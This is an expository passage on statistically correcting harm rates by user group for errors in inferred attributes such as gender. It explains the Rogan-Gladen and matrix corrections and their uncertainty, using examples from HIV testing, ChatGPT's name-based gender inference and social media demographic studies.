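# Correcting harm rates by user group for classifier error when AI users' sensitive attributes are inferred

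## What is being estimated, and why are the raw figures wrong?

Companies that run AI chatbots, and researchers who study them, may want to know whether some groups of users come to harm more often than others, such as when a chatbot encourages a delusion or gives dangerous medical advice. To compare women with men, or one ethnic group with another, an analyst needs to know which group each user belongs to and whether harm occurred. Usage logs often contain neither, only conversations and a few account details. For example, the account data in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT's consumer users, included the time of each user's first visit, country of registration, subscription plan and self-reported age bracket, but not gender.

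Analysts therefore guess each user's sensitive attribute, such as gender, age, ethnicity or religion. A program looks up the user's first name in a list of men's and women's names, or a language model infers the attribute from the conversation. The true group is the one a person really belongs to, which in practice means the one they report, and the inferred group is the one the program assigns. A program that sorts cases into classes is called a classifier, and classifiers get some cases wrong. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with diagnostic tests. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula, now called the Rogan-Gladen correction, that calculates the true share of sick people from the share who test positive, if the test's error rates are known.

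### Three different numbers

Suppose a company asks whether its chatbot harms women more often than men. The answer compares two harm rates, the share of women who came to harm and the share of men who did, as a difference or a ratio. If 10% of women and 5% of men come to harm, the difference is five percentage points and the ratio is two. The share of users who are women is a separate quantity, and the easiest to produce. Statisticians call the true share of a class its prevalence.

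These numbers are easy to confuse, and confusing them is risky because wrong labels distort each one by a different amount. The 1978 formula, in its original form, applies only to a share. The unit also matters, because a harm rate per user and a harm rate per conversation can rank two groups differently. Someone who holds 500 conversations has more chances to encounter harm than someone who holds five.

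### What wrong group labels do

Take 100 users, 20 of them women, and a classifier that guesses gender from first names.

| | Classified as women | Classified as men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Men | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

A confusion matrix is a table of assigned against true classes. Corrections use the matrix with each row divided by its total, which here gives 0.8 and 0.2 for women and 0.1 and 0.9 for men. If "woman" counts as the positive result, the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, since it recognises 16 of the 20 women, and its specificity is 90%, since it recognises 72 of the 80 men. Overall, it classifies 88 of the 100 people correctly.

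The classifier labels 24 people as women when there are only 20 women, and a third of those 24 are men. Men outnumber women four to one here, so even a small error rate among men mislabels many of them. In a group of 50 women and 50 men, the same classifier would undercount women instead. It would label 40 of the women and 5 of the men as women, giving a share of 45% instead of 50%. The raw share is correct only if exactly a third of the users are women.

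The log alone is not enough to fill in such a table. Doing so requires a validation sample, a set of cases where both the classifier's label and the true label are known. For gender, getting the true labels generally means asking some of the users.

Classifier error distorts harm rates in a different way, by mixing the two groups. In this example, the table is scaled up to 10,000 users, and 10% of the 2,000 women and 5% of the 8,000 men are harmed. We assume for now that the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people. The 2,400 people it calls women are then 1,600 women, 160 of them harmed, and 800 men, 40 of them harmed, which gives a harm rate of 200 in 2,400, or 8.3%. The 7,600 people it calls men include 400 women, and their harm rate is 5.3%. The raw figures therefore understate the disparity considerably, showing a difference of about three percentage points instead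 of five and a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2.

Random classification errors don't cancel out in a larger log. Every man misclassified as a woman brings the lower male harm rate into the women's average, and every woman misclassified as a man brings the higher female rate into the men's, so the errors push the two averages towards each other. With ten million users the estimate is still 8.3%, with a much narrower margin of error around the wrong number. This problem is familiar in automated text analysis. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) warned that even highly accurate classifiers produce misleading results when the later analysis ignores their errors, and found in a literature review that communication scholars largely do ignore them.

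The example also assumes that the classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people. If it doesn't, the raw difference can be too large instead of too small, or can have the wrong sign.

### What wrong harm labels do

The second fact, whether harm occurred, usually comes from a classifier too. A harm label is a yes-or-no judgment that a conversation or user met some definition of harm, and with millions of private conversations, a language model normally makes that judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, used automated classifiers to rate conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from "none" to "severe", on whether they might distort a user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. No person reviewed the raw transcripts. Applying a cutoff to such a scale produces a harm label with its own sensitivity and specificity.

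False alarms matter far more for serious harms than they did in the gender table, because serious harms are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break the rules, and the model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million items, the model makes 900 correct detections and 999 false ones. About half of the flagged items therefore broke no rules, and the measured rate is 90% too high, even though the model's specificity is 99.9%.

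The labeller's errors can distort the ratio between two groups' harm rates much more than the difference. If harm occurs in 0.2% of women's conversations and 0.1% of men's, and the group labels are perfect, the measured rates with the same labeller are 0.28% and 0.19%. The difference barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.09 points, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates. But the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, so the data would no longer show that women face twice the risk.

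*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the 1978 formula to correct rates measured by a language model, with human annotations as the validation sample. This corrects for errors in one label, but a harm rate by inferred group depends on two, one for harm and one for group.

### How OpenAI sorts users by name

The large AI companies currently infer users' gender, and OpenAI has described its method in some detail. Chatterji and colleagues took a global random sample of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT users' first names and looked them up in public datasets that link names to genders: the World Gender Name Dictionary, the US Social Security list of popular names, and datasets of popular Brazilian and Latin American names. They classed a name as "Unknown" if the datasets lacked it, flagged it as ambiguous, or disagreed significantly about it. The published gender shares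 exclude these names.

Of the remaining weekly active users, around 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 48% by June 2025. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the share with typically feminine names, which rose from 37% of users with classifiable names in January 2024 to 52% by July 2025. The study also compares how often the two inferred groups make different kinds of request, which has the same structure as comparing their harm rates. Users with feminine names were relatively more likely to ask for writing and practical guidance, and users with masculine names for technical help, information and images.

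The study reports very little about error in the name step. Its researchers checked five classifiers that sort messages (by topic, for instance, or by whether they concern work) against human judgments of conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The validation appendix has a section on each of the five but none on names. The description of the name method gives no sensitivity or specificity and does not state how many users were classed as Unknown. The study does use careful wording, referring to "typically feminine" names and to what the figures suggest. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* goes a little further, acknowledging that a first name does not always reveal gender and calling the result a best approximation. It also explains that OpenAI does not collect users' gender, so the log contains nothing to check the guesses against. To get error rates for its own users, OpenAI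 would have to ask some of them their gender or find it outside the log.

The gap probably doesn't matter much for the broad trend. If a classifier's error rates stay constant, mislabelling can only shrink a change in a share over time, so the fall from 80% masculine to 48% would, if anything, understate the real shift. But the error rates may not have stayed constant, because the same study found that use grew faster in low- and middle-income countries, which changes the mix of names.

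The evidence that women have overtaken men is weaker. Suppose the lookup mislabels 10% of women and 2% of men. An evenly split user base would then appear as 46% feminine. If the two error rates were swapped, it would appear as 54%. The reported 52% lies between these figures, so lookup errors alone could produce it from an even split. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* opened by reporting that women were now using ChatGPT slightly more than men. A few lines later, it rightly cautioned that names can indicate broad trends but are not a scientifically accurate measure of use by gender, which undermines its opening claim.

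Leaving out the Unknown names creates a separate problem, even if every assigned label is correct. Suppose half of 1,000 users are women, and the datasets classify the names of 400 men but only 300 women. Women then make up 43% of the classified users instead of 50%. For harm rates, the bigger concern is that the excluded users may be harmed at a different rate from the rest. Their names will tend to come from countries and languages the datasets cover poorly, and a chatbot may well serve those users worse.

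OpenAI now publishes regular usage figures as OpenAI Signals. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, still estimates the gender mix from names and excludes names that are not typically masculine or feminine. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in that release, the share of requests from users with feminine names rose from 42.2% in July 2024 to 51.8% in September 2026. These are shares of messages, so they do not continue the 2025 study's series, which counted users.

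According to the README for the first Signals release, OpenAI accepted a name only if more than 95% of people with that name in the reference data were of one gender, and it described the resulting label as "not self-identified gender". This strict cut-off removes the names most likely to be mislabelled. Lockhart (2023), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives the example of Leslie: if 77% of Leslies are women, a program that calls every Leslie a woman mislabels the other 23%. OpenAI's rule would exclude Leslie, but removing such names enlarges the excluded group.

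The 95% cut-off ensures that at most one label in twenty is wrong only if users resemble the people in the reference data. Suppose women make up 95% of the people with a certain name in a population with equal numbers of men and women. In a user base that is 80% male, as ChatGPT's seems to have been at first, women would make up only about 83% of the users with that name, assuming the name itself doesn't affect who signs up. The average error would be smaller, because many names are far above the cut-off. But the 95% still can't serve as the sensitivity in a confusion matrix, because it describes how many people with a feminine name are women, whereas sensitivity is the share of women whom the lookup labels as women.

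Surveys can supply the true group because respondents report it themselves. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026 in which men and women were equally likely to say they use chatbots, though men used them more often. The difference in frequency is slightly at odds with the finding that users with feminine names send over half of ChatGPT's messages. However, the survey covers one country and all chatbots, so the mismatch isn't firm evidence about errors in the name labels.

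Anthropic has used name labels to estimate something closer to a harm rate. Its survey of 1,260 researchers, *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), found that those with typically male names had adopted coding agents (AI tools that write and run analysis code on their own) at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names. The post gives no error rate for its name classification. If the errors were unrelated to who uses coding agents, the true ratio is larger than the reported one, but the post gives no way to check whether they were.

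Names are also the more comfortable case. Many logs that researchers can obtain have had the names removed, which leaves only the text, and a model that reads text can do far worse: in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), one took half of the women in the study for men. (A test like OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which looks at how a user's name changes the responses, avoids the difficulty because it concerns the name and not the person behind it.)

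Error rates that large make an uncorrected comparison hard to defend, and a correction has been available since 1978. It was designed for disease tests, and researchers later used the same reasoning to estimate the make-up of social media audiences. Both uses estimate the share of people who belong to a group. A harm rate by user group also depends on a harm label, which may be wrong too, and both labels may come from the same conversation. These differences raise the question of whether the correction still works for AI logs.

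## How does the classical correction work?

A classifier with known error rates distorts a share predictably, so an analyst can work backwards to the true share. In the gender example, the classifier labels 24 of 100 users as women. An analyst who knows that it correctly labels 80% of women and 90% of men can calculate that the true number is 20.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the share of people who test positive "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. The idea of adjusting that share is older. Damke and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, trace the two-class version back at least to Gart and Buck in 1966.

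### Deriving the formula

Call the true share p and the observed share m, and write Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Everyone with a positive label is either a true member of the class whom the classifier recognised or a non-member whom it mislabelled. The first kind make up Se × p of the population and the second kind (1 − Sp) × (1 − p), so

m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Multiplying out the last product gives

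m = Se × p + (1 − Sp) − (1 − Sp) × p

and collecting the two terms that contain p gives

m = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

Subtracting (1 − Sp) from both sides and dividing by (Se + Sp − 1) leaves the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the gender example, this is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 0.20. With 100 users, the numerator is equivalent to taking the 24 labelled as women and subtracting 10, the number of false positives there would be if all 100 were men. Only 80 are men, and they produce eight false positives, so this subtracts two too many. The 24 also exclude four women whom the classifier missed. Dividing 14 by 0.7 corrects for both errors and gives 20 women.

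The correction works only on totals. It shows that 20 of the 100 users are women, but not which of the 24 people labelled as women are men.

### What the denominator measures

The third equation describes a straight line. If the log contained no women, the classifier would still label 10% of the users as women, and if it contained only women, the classifier would label 80% of them as women. True shares from 0% to 100% therefore produce labeled shares from 10% to 80%, a range of 70 points. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is the width of that range. Statisticians call this width Youden's index and often write it as J.

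J also determines how much of a true difference between two populations appears in the labels. If the error rates are the same in both populations, the observed difference equals J times the true difference. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, derives this by subtracting one population's observed share from the other's, which cancels the term 1 − Sp. With J at 0.7, a true rise of ten percentage points in the share of women appears as a rise of seven.

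If J is zero, the classifier gives a positive label to members and non-members equally often. For example, a classifier that labels 30% of women and 30% of men as women will report a 30% share of women whatever the true share is. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a short teaching article for epidemiologists, that the observed share and the error rates then give no information about the true share. The correction divides by zero in this case, and no other formula could recover the true share from the same quantities.

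J can be zero even when accuracy is high. In a log that is 95% male, a program that labels everyone a man is right 95% of the time, but its sensitivity to women is 0% and its specificity is 100%, so J is zero.

J can also be negative, when non-members get the positive label more often than members do. Rogan and Gladen would not have called such a procedure a test, but the formula still works, because a classifier that is reliably wrong is informative once the analyst knows it is wrong. In a supplement, Edwards and colleagues calculated the observed share for many combinations of sensitivity and specificity and recovered the true share except when J was exactly zero. If J is close to zero and the validation sample is too small to establish J's sign, the corrected figure can swing from one extreme to the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* recommends reporting that uncertainty and warns against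 dropping, without disclosure, the simulated validation samples in which J is zero or negative.

### More than two classes

Age bands and ethnic groups usually need more than two classes, so the analyst needs the full confusion matrix, C, rather than one sensitivity and one specificity. Here is an invented example for three age bands. Each column represents a true class and sums to one.

| Assigned band | Truly under 25 | Truly 25 to 44 | Truly 45 or over |
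|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 25 to 44 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 45 or over | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the true shares are 30%, 50% and 20%. The classifier puts 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% of the users in the youngest band, which is 36%. The same sum along the other rows gives 40% and 24%. In matrix notation, with m and p now standing for lists of observed and true shares, m = Cp. An analyst who has only the observed 36%, 40% and 24% has three equations with three unknowns, and solves them by multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the matrix:

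p = C⁻¹m

This returns 30%, 50% and 20%.

With two classes, the first row of C is Se and 1 − Sp, and the second row is 1 − Se and Sp. C has an inverse only if its determinant, Se × Sp − (1 − Sp) × (1 − Se), is not zero. This determinant simplifies to Se + Sp − 1. The first row of the inverse is Sp and −(1 − Sp), each divided by the determinant. Multiplying this row by the observed shares m and 1 − m gives (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1), the same formula as before.

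A larger matrix can lack an inverse for less obvious reasons. If the classifier spreads two age bands over the labels in identical proportions, their columns are equal, and we can recover the bands' combined share but not the split between them. The matrix also has no inverse if one column is a mixture of the others. Suppose the column for ages 25 to 44 were the average of the columns for the younger and older bands. A log containing only people aged 25 to 44 would then produce the same mix of labels as one split evenly between the young and the old, even though no two columns are equal.

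Machine-learning researchers call this method "adjusted classify and count" and the general task of estimating class shares "quantification". They usually cite Forman's *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (2005) for the method. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) gives the two-class version as (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate). The true-positive rate is Se and the false-positive rate is 1 − Sp, so this is the same formula as Rogan and Gladen's.

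Damke and Hüllermeier note that a good classifier keeps the total number of errors low, whereas a good estimate of a share requires equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, however many there are. In the gender example, the two kinds of error are equal in number when a third of the users are women.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the analyst chooses the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. The cut-off that classifies the most cases correctly is not necessarily the best one for the correction, so some methods choose the one that makes J largest. Another method, Median Sweep, applies the correction at many cut-offs and takes the median result. When Schumacher and colleagues compared 24 methods on 40 datasets, Median Sweep was among the best for two classes. All the methods did noticeably worse with more than two classes, which is discouraging for anyone comparing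 several ethnic groups.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

The formula treats its three inputs as exact, but each is an estimate from a limited number of people. An error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the corrected share by 1/J points. A one-point error in sensitivity moves it by about p/J points, since sensitivity matters only for true members, and a one-point error in specificity moves it by about (1 − p)/J points. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the sampling variance of its input and adding up gives the variance of the corrected share:

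Var(p) = [ m(1 − m)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of people in the main data, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true members and true non-members in the validation sample. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error.

The first term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error in the observed share, which shrinks as the log grows. The second comes from uncertainty in the sensitivity and contributes little when the class is rare. The third comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which contributes almost in full when the class is rare. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms, multiplying the standard error by 1.4 when J is 0.7 and by 5 when J is 0.2.

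A company with millions of users can ignore the first term, but adding users does not reduce the other two. If the gender classifier's error rates were estimated from 100 women and 100 men, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points even in an infinitely large log. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2021), a study of surveys for coronavirus antibodies, points out that enlarging the validation samples can improve precision more than enlarging the main study.

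Analysts often leave out the second and third terms. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticise the correction for assuming that the test's precision "is known with certainty". This is a fair criticism of how people use the correction, but Rogan and Gladen's paper also gave the longer formula.

A 95% confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which assumes that chance errors follow a bell curve. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes the resulting interval as known to perform poorly. It did better in simulations by Rosin and colleagues, where it contained the true share about 95% of the time in almost every scenario, but only 90% or 91% of the time when the true share was 1% and the specificity 99%. Serious harms are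 also rare, so intervals for corrected harm rates would often have this problem. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on thousands of random resamples of the data. The resampling has to include the validation data, or it will omit the same two terms.

### An HIV survey with 32 validated negatives

Edwards and colleagues illustrate the correction with a health survey in East Africa. Of 244 pregnant participants, 225 agreed to take a rapid HIV test, and 12 of them tested positive, or 5.3%. The error rates came from a separate study of the same test in pregnant women, *Evaluation of a 4th generation rapid HIV test* (2012). There the test detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 0.941, and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected women, a specificity of 0.969. (The article's text prints the first fraction as 208 / (208 + 31), but its table shows 13 missed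 infections, and 208 / 221 is what gives 0.941.) The corrected share is

(0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 0.024

or 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself. Working out the three terms separately shows where it comes from.

| Source of uncertainty | Women | Contribution to variance | Proportion of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 225 | 0.00027 | 20% |
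| Sensitivity | 221 | 0.0000002 | under 0.1% |
| Specificity | 32 | 0.00109 | 80% |

Four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity on only 32 uninfected women. If the specificity were known exactly, the standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 3.7. Testing ten times as many women in the main survey would reduce the standard error only to 3.3 points, whereas validating the test on ten times as many uninfected women would reduce it to about 1.9.

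The correction depends on one woman, the single false positive among the 32. With no false positives, the specificity would have been 100% and the corrected share 5.7%, slightly above the raw figure. With two, the corrected share would have been −1.0%. Edwards and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.0% to 9.7%, and its lower end would be well below zero if it were not cut off there.

The correction may also have made this estimate worse. *Identifying HIV infection in South African women* (2011) measured the specificity of the test's antibody component in pregnant women at 100%, with a 95% interval from 98.6% to 100%. With that range and the sensitivity of 0.941, the formula gives a corrected share between 4.2% and 5.7%, which includes the raw 5.3% but not the corrected 2.4%. The formula is not at fault, since the published standard error is large enough that 2.4% is hardly distinguishable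 from 5.3%. But a reader who saw only the two percentages would probably trust the corrected one more.

### Estimates below 0% or above 100%

The formula can produce an impossible share, such as −1%, and according to Izbicki and colleagues it often does. When J is positive, this happens if the observed share is below the false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, or above the sensitivity. The gender classifier labels at least 10% and at most 80% of any population as women. If it labels 7% of a log as women, the corrected share is −4.3%, because no mixture of women and men with those error rates could have produced 7%.

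Chance alone can sometimes explain a corrected share below zero. Rosin and colleagues reanalysed a 2020 survey of 2,973 patients without symptoms in North Carolina, 24 of whom (0.81%) tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. In the validation sample, 1.08% of the blood samples assumed to be negative had tested positive, so the corrected share was slightly below zero. But that 1.08% was only three of 277 samples. With two false positives, the estimate would have been about 0.1%, an unremarkable figure early in the pandemic.

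The other explanation is that the error rates are wrong for this population. Suppose the gender classifier's specificity of 90% was estimated from 2,000 men. Its standard error would be about 0.7 points, so an observed share of 7% would be more than four standard errors below the expected minimum of 10%, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce. The men in the log must be easier to recognise than the men in the validation sample, and the analyst needs new error rates.

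Analysts usually replace an impossible estimate with the nearest possible one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to a language-model judge, does this by setting negative results to zero. With several classes, analysts can instead look for the shares between 0% and 100%, summing to 100%, that come closest to reproducing the observed labels, as Damke and Hüllermeier do. Both methods produce a publishable number but hide the impossible estimate, which is a warning sign. Setting negative results to zero also causes bias, because it removes errors in only one direction. In simulations by Rosin and colleagues, estimates cut off at zero were too high on average when the true share was 5% or less and the specificity 95% or less, while the uncut estimates were almost unbiased. It is better to report the uncut figure alongside the cut one.

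Estimates just inside the limit deserve the same suspicion. *Information bias*, a chapter on measurement error from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, gives an example from a study of opium use and cancer. In that study, 401 of 3,065 people without cancer, about 13%, said that they used opium. A validation study put the specificity of such answers between 87% and 96%. With a sensitivity of 50%, the corrected number of users is 605 if the specificity is 96%, and 7 if it is 87%. Both numbers are possible, but at 87% the formula treats nearly every reported user as a false positive.

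A result between 0% and 100% is also weak evidence that the error rates are right. If the gender classifier's specificity in the log were 95% rather than the assumed 90%, an observed share of 24% would mean that 25% of users were women. The formula, using 90%, would still return a plausible 20%.

### What the formula assumes

For a single label, the correction needs an invertible matrix and error rates that apply to the population under study. The second requirement is harder to meet. The true shares can differ between the validation sample and the log, which the method is designed to handle, but the error rates for each class must be the same in both. Damke and Hüllermeier call this condition prior probability shift, meaning that the class proportions change while the mix of cases within each class stays the same.

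The HIV test's sensitivity, for example, depends on that mix. In the validation study, the test detected all 189 established infections but only 19 of the 32 recent ones, which were in women who had not yet developed antibodies that the standard tests could detect. The overall sensitivity of 94.1% is an average over those two groups, so it would be lower in a population where a larger share of infections were recent.

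The correction can still work when a classifier recognises some women better than others, as long as the validation sample contains them in the same proportions as the target population. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that if the validation data are a simple random sample of the target population, using overall error rates gives a prevalence estimate with little bias, even when error rates vary between kinds of people. Without such a sample, the analyst has to account for those differences, for example by correcting the estimate for each kind of person separately and then combining the results.

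Suppose a name classifier recognises 95% of women whose names its dataset covers well and 50% of other women. If two-thirds of the women in the validation sample have well-covered names, the classifier's sensitivity there is 80%. If only one-third of the women in a log have such names, its sensitivity there is 65%. If half the users in that log are women and the specificity is 90%, the classifier labels 37.5% of users as women, and a correction that uses the validation sample's 80% sensitivity raises this only to 39%.

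## What did the correction achieve for demographic inference on social media?

Social media gave sociologists records of what millions of people say and whom they talk to, but usually not their gender, age or ethnicity. To estimate what share of a platform's users are women, or over 40, researchers train classifiers on profile information such as names, pictures, short biographies or posts. They then use the classifier to label a sample of accounts and count the labels. As in the gender example, the count is wrong unless the two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

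Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, built the matrix correction into a complete procedure for this task. They also had to solve a sampling problem, because outsiders rarely have a list of a platform's users to draw from at random.

### Walk, label, correct

The procedure starts at any account, moves to a randomly chosen contact, then to one of that person's contacts, and continues for a few thousand steps. This reaches well-connected accounts too often. An account with 50 contacts is ten times as likely to turn up as one with five, so the researchers give it a tenth of the weight. They then establish the true group of some of the sampled accounts, train a classifier on these, and use it to label the rest. They also use the accounts whose group they know to estimate the confusion matrix, and multiply the observed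 group shares by its inverse to get the corrected shares.

Berry and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated networks of 10,000 accounts, 20% of them in a minority whose members strongly preferred to connect with each other. When the classifier mislabelled 20% of each group, the uncorrected estimate of the minority share was around 30%. (The expected figure is 32%, made up of 16 points from correctly labelled minority accounts and 16 from mislabelled majority accounts.) The corrected estimates centred on the true 20%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 accounts barely changed the error of the uncorrected estimate.

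Real classifiers can instead understate a minority's share. Training usually rewards a classifier for the number of individual cases it gets right, which favours the larger group. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, ran several name classifiers on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. A tool based on US census surname lists labelled 82% of the Black voters as White, and put the Black share of the sample at 5.5% when it was 25%. Those figures imply a J of only about 0.15, so a correction would multiply the standard error of the observed share by nearly seven.

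The simulations also showed that the correction increases variance. If a classifier recognises both groups equally well, its recall (the share of each group it correctly identifies) determines J and therefore the variance. Berry and colleagues give the variance multipliers for the first two rows below, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Recall in both groups | J | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
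|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |

They conclude that a recall above 0.8 gives reasonable estimates and that variance rises quickly below that level. The correction improved estimates of a group's share at every error rate they tried, up to 30%. But for the share of friendships that fall within a group, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the truth once the error rate reached 30%.

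These multipliers leave out uncertainty in the confusion matrix, the first limitation Berry and colleagues list. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error from 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points when recall is 0.8, the walk covers 3,000 accounts (treated as a simple random sample), and the matrix is estimated from 100 minority and 400 majority accounts.

The team also tested the correction on real networks, including Pokec, a Slovak social network whose users state their gender and age, and got comparable results. But they set the error rates themselves in these tests too. The experiments therefore show that the correction works when the error rates are right, but they don't show how often a researcher will have the right rates.

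### The stable-features assumption

The procedure depends on the condition that Damke and Hüllermeier call prior probability shift. Berry and colleagues state it in terms of the features the classifier uses, whose distribution within each true group must be the same among the labelled accounts as on the platform:

P_train(X = x | Y = y) = P_population(X = x | Y = y)

where X stands for the features and Y for the true group.

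In their example of a failure, the labelled set includes men only if they own a car, and the classifier takes car ownership into account. As with the well-covered names, the labelled set then gives too high a sensitivity, and the corrected estimate can be worse than the uncorrected one. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 95% of men in the labelled set but only 80% on the platform, and mislabels 10% of women as men. If men are half the users, it labels 45% of users as men, and correcting with the 95% gives 41%, which is further from the true 50%.

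This is why researchers draw the sample before labelling accounts. When the labelled accounts are a random part of the walk, and the walk represents the platform, the assumption holds apart from chance differences. It may not hold for a ready-made classifier whose error rates come from someone else's data, and the researcher cannot check it without obtaining true labels for some of the accounts in the new sample.

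### Who is on the platform at all

Even a perfectly corrected share describes only the platform's users, but many studies are about a country's population. Twitter's users in Britain, for instance, were younger and more often male than the British public. *TED-On*, a framework for errors in platform data, classes misclassification as a measurement error and the difference between users and the population as a representation error. A misclassification correction addresses only the measurement error, so a separate selection correction is needed for the representation error.

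In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) worked on selection. Their classifier, M3, works in 32 languages and uses a Twitter user's two account names, biography and profile picture to infer gender, one of four age bands, and whether the account belongs to an organisation, because gender doesn't apply to organisations. They tested it on 4,732 profiles labelled by crowdworkers, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. M3 scored 0.92 for gender and 0.90 for organisations, but only 0.43 for age. The crowdworkers also agreed much less about age than about gender.

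They left out users' tweets, partly because many users appear only once or twice in a sample of tweets. They also did so because most later studies analyse the tweets, and labels inferred from the same words could bias those studies' results. Inferring both the group label and the harm label from the text of a chatbot conversation poses the same risk.

Wang and colleagues corrected for selection by estimating the probability that a person of a given age and gender is on Twitter. If one in ten young men and one in fifty older women use it, 100 accounts represent 1,000 young men or 5,000 older women. The researchers estimated these probabilities by comparing the inferred demographics of 3.2 million users with census counts for small regions of 30 European countries, then predicted the population of regions they had held out. The average error was 88% when they used only the total number of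 accounts and 54% when they used inferred age and gender together. A model that also used the census breakdown by age and gender, and worked with logarithms, reduced it to 33%. The error was 81% for a country not used to fit the model, so the probabilities do not transfer well between countries.

Their method uses M3's labels without correcting them for error. Each estimated probability of joining Twitter, such as that for women in their thirties, therefore also depends on how likely M3 is to classify members of that group correctly. This may matter little when predicting a region's total population, because the regression can compensate for errors that are similar across regions. It matters more when researchers use the labels to reweight people.

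On the earlier platform, 20 in 100 users are women and the classifier labels 24 as women. If women are half of the country, an analyst might give the users labelled as women half of the total weight and those labelled as men the other half. But eight of the 24 users labelled as women are men, and four of the 76 labelled as men are women. Women therefore make up only 36% of the reweighted sample, although users labelled as women make up 50%.

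Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, found that weighting users by inferred attributes can make predictions less accurate. They predicted four health and well-being measures for about 2,000 US counties from residents' tweets. Without weighting, the predictions correlated with official figures at 0.64 on average. Weighting users by their inferred age lowered this to 0.49, and weighting by age, gender, income and education together gave 0.63 or 0.54, depending on the method.

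Giorgi and colleagues blamed sparsely filled categories and the inferred attributes themselves, which the models shift towards the average of their training data. Adjusting the inferred ages to match a national survey of Twitter users raised the result from 0.49 to 0.59, still worse than no weighting. Weighting improved the predictions only after they had also merged or smoothed the sparse categories. Using inferred groups to correct for selection requires solving the misclassification problem first.

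The correction also depends on how the sample is drawn. In the simulations by Berry and colleagues, the corrected share remained biased under snowball sampling, which follows all of an account's contacts and then all of theirs, because the sample still contained the wrong mix of people after the matrix had corrected the labels.

### What language models infer from a profile

Researchers no longer need to train a classifier for this task. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave language models with web access nothing but a person's username on X, formerly Twitter. The models looked up the profile and chose from a short list of answers. The main test used 1,384 accounts whose owners had reported their own attributes in a 2018 survey. These are the accuracies of two OpenAI models with the prompt that the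 team chose for its main results:

| Attribute | Possible answers | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 78% | 79% |
| Age | 4 | 72% | 90% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 88% | 65% |
| Political orientation | 3 | 59% | 42% |

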